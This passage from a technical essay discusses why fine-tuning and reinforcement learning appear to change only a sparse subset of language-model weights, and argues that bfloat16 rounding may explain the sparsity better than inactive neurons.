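On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than either full fine-tuning or LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models. These models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the new data gave only a weak signal, models retained more with a different scoring rule, based on KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

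Low activation explains only part of this success, because it keeps unused slots unchanged, while the ranking also protects slots that the new data use. The high-scoring slots resemble Clemente and colleagues' specific neurons, which had large gradients on new facts but hadn't been heavily used before. In both cases, the best place for new knowledge seems to be a part of the model that responds to the new data and does little else, which isn't the same as a part that rarely fires.

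### Why reinforcement learning changes so few weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers by rewarding the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that it changed only 5–30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. This held for seven training algorithms, including DPO, and ten language models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same range and reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changes many more weights.

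The pattern of changes doesn't fit an explanation based on closed gates. If a ReLU neuron's gate stayed closed throughout training, none of its weights would change, but if the gate opened on even a few tokens, nearly all of its weights would receive gradient. Low activation should therefore leave whole neurons unchanged, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates to almost every weight matrix were nearly full-rank, meaning that they covered almost every independent direction.

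Leaving whole neurons unchanged would make it difficult for an update to the gate weights to cover every dimension of the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If only 20% of a layer's neurons changed, the update could cover at most 54% of those dimensions. Covering them all would require changing at least 37% of the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has more neurons per layer for the same number of dimensions, so its minimum is 29%, near the top of the range that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

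The changes were also about equally sparse in nearly all the weight matrices. Attention matrices have no neuron gates, so closed gates can't explain their unchanged weights.

The learning rate and numerical precision explain this better. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values bfloat16 can store are about 0.00012 apart, so if a weight is 0.02, a change of less than 0.00006 disappears when the program rounds it.

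This table assumes that a model's weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 and that training moves each one by the same amount.

| Total movement of each weight | Share that differ after rounding |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 88% |

Training could therefore move every weight and still appear to have changed only 15% of them. Reinforcement learning often uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, and in this example, moving the weights ten times as far is enough to make a sparse update dense.

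Mukherjee and colleagues found that different random seeds, datasets and algorithms changed many of the same weights, which rounding could also explain. The gaps between bfloat16 values are narrower near zero, so an update too small to change a large weight can still change a small one. The same small weights would therefore tend to change in every run, and they're scattered across all the matrices.

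These calculations show only that rounding could produce the pattern. If the changed weights were no smaller than the rest, rounding would be an unlikely cause. A more direct test would be to repeat the training with 32-bit weights and compare them before any rounding.
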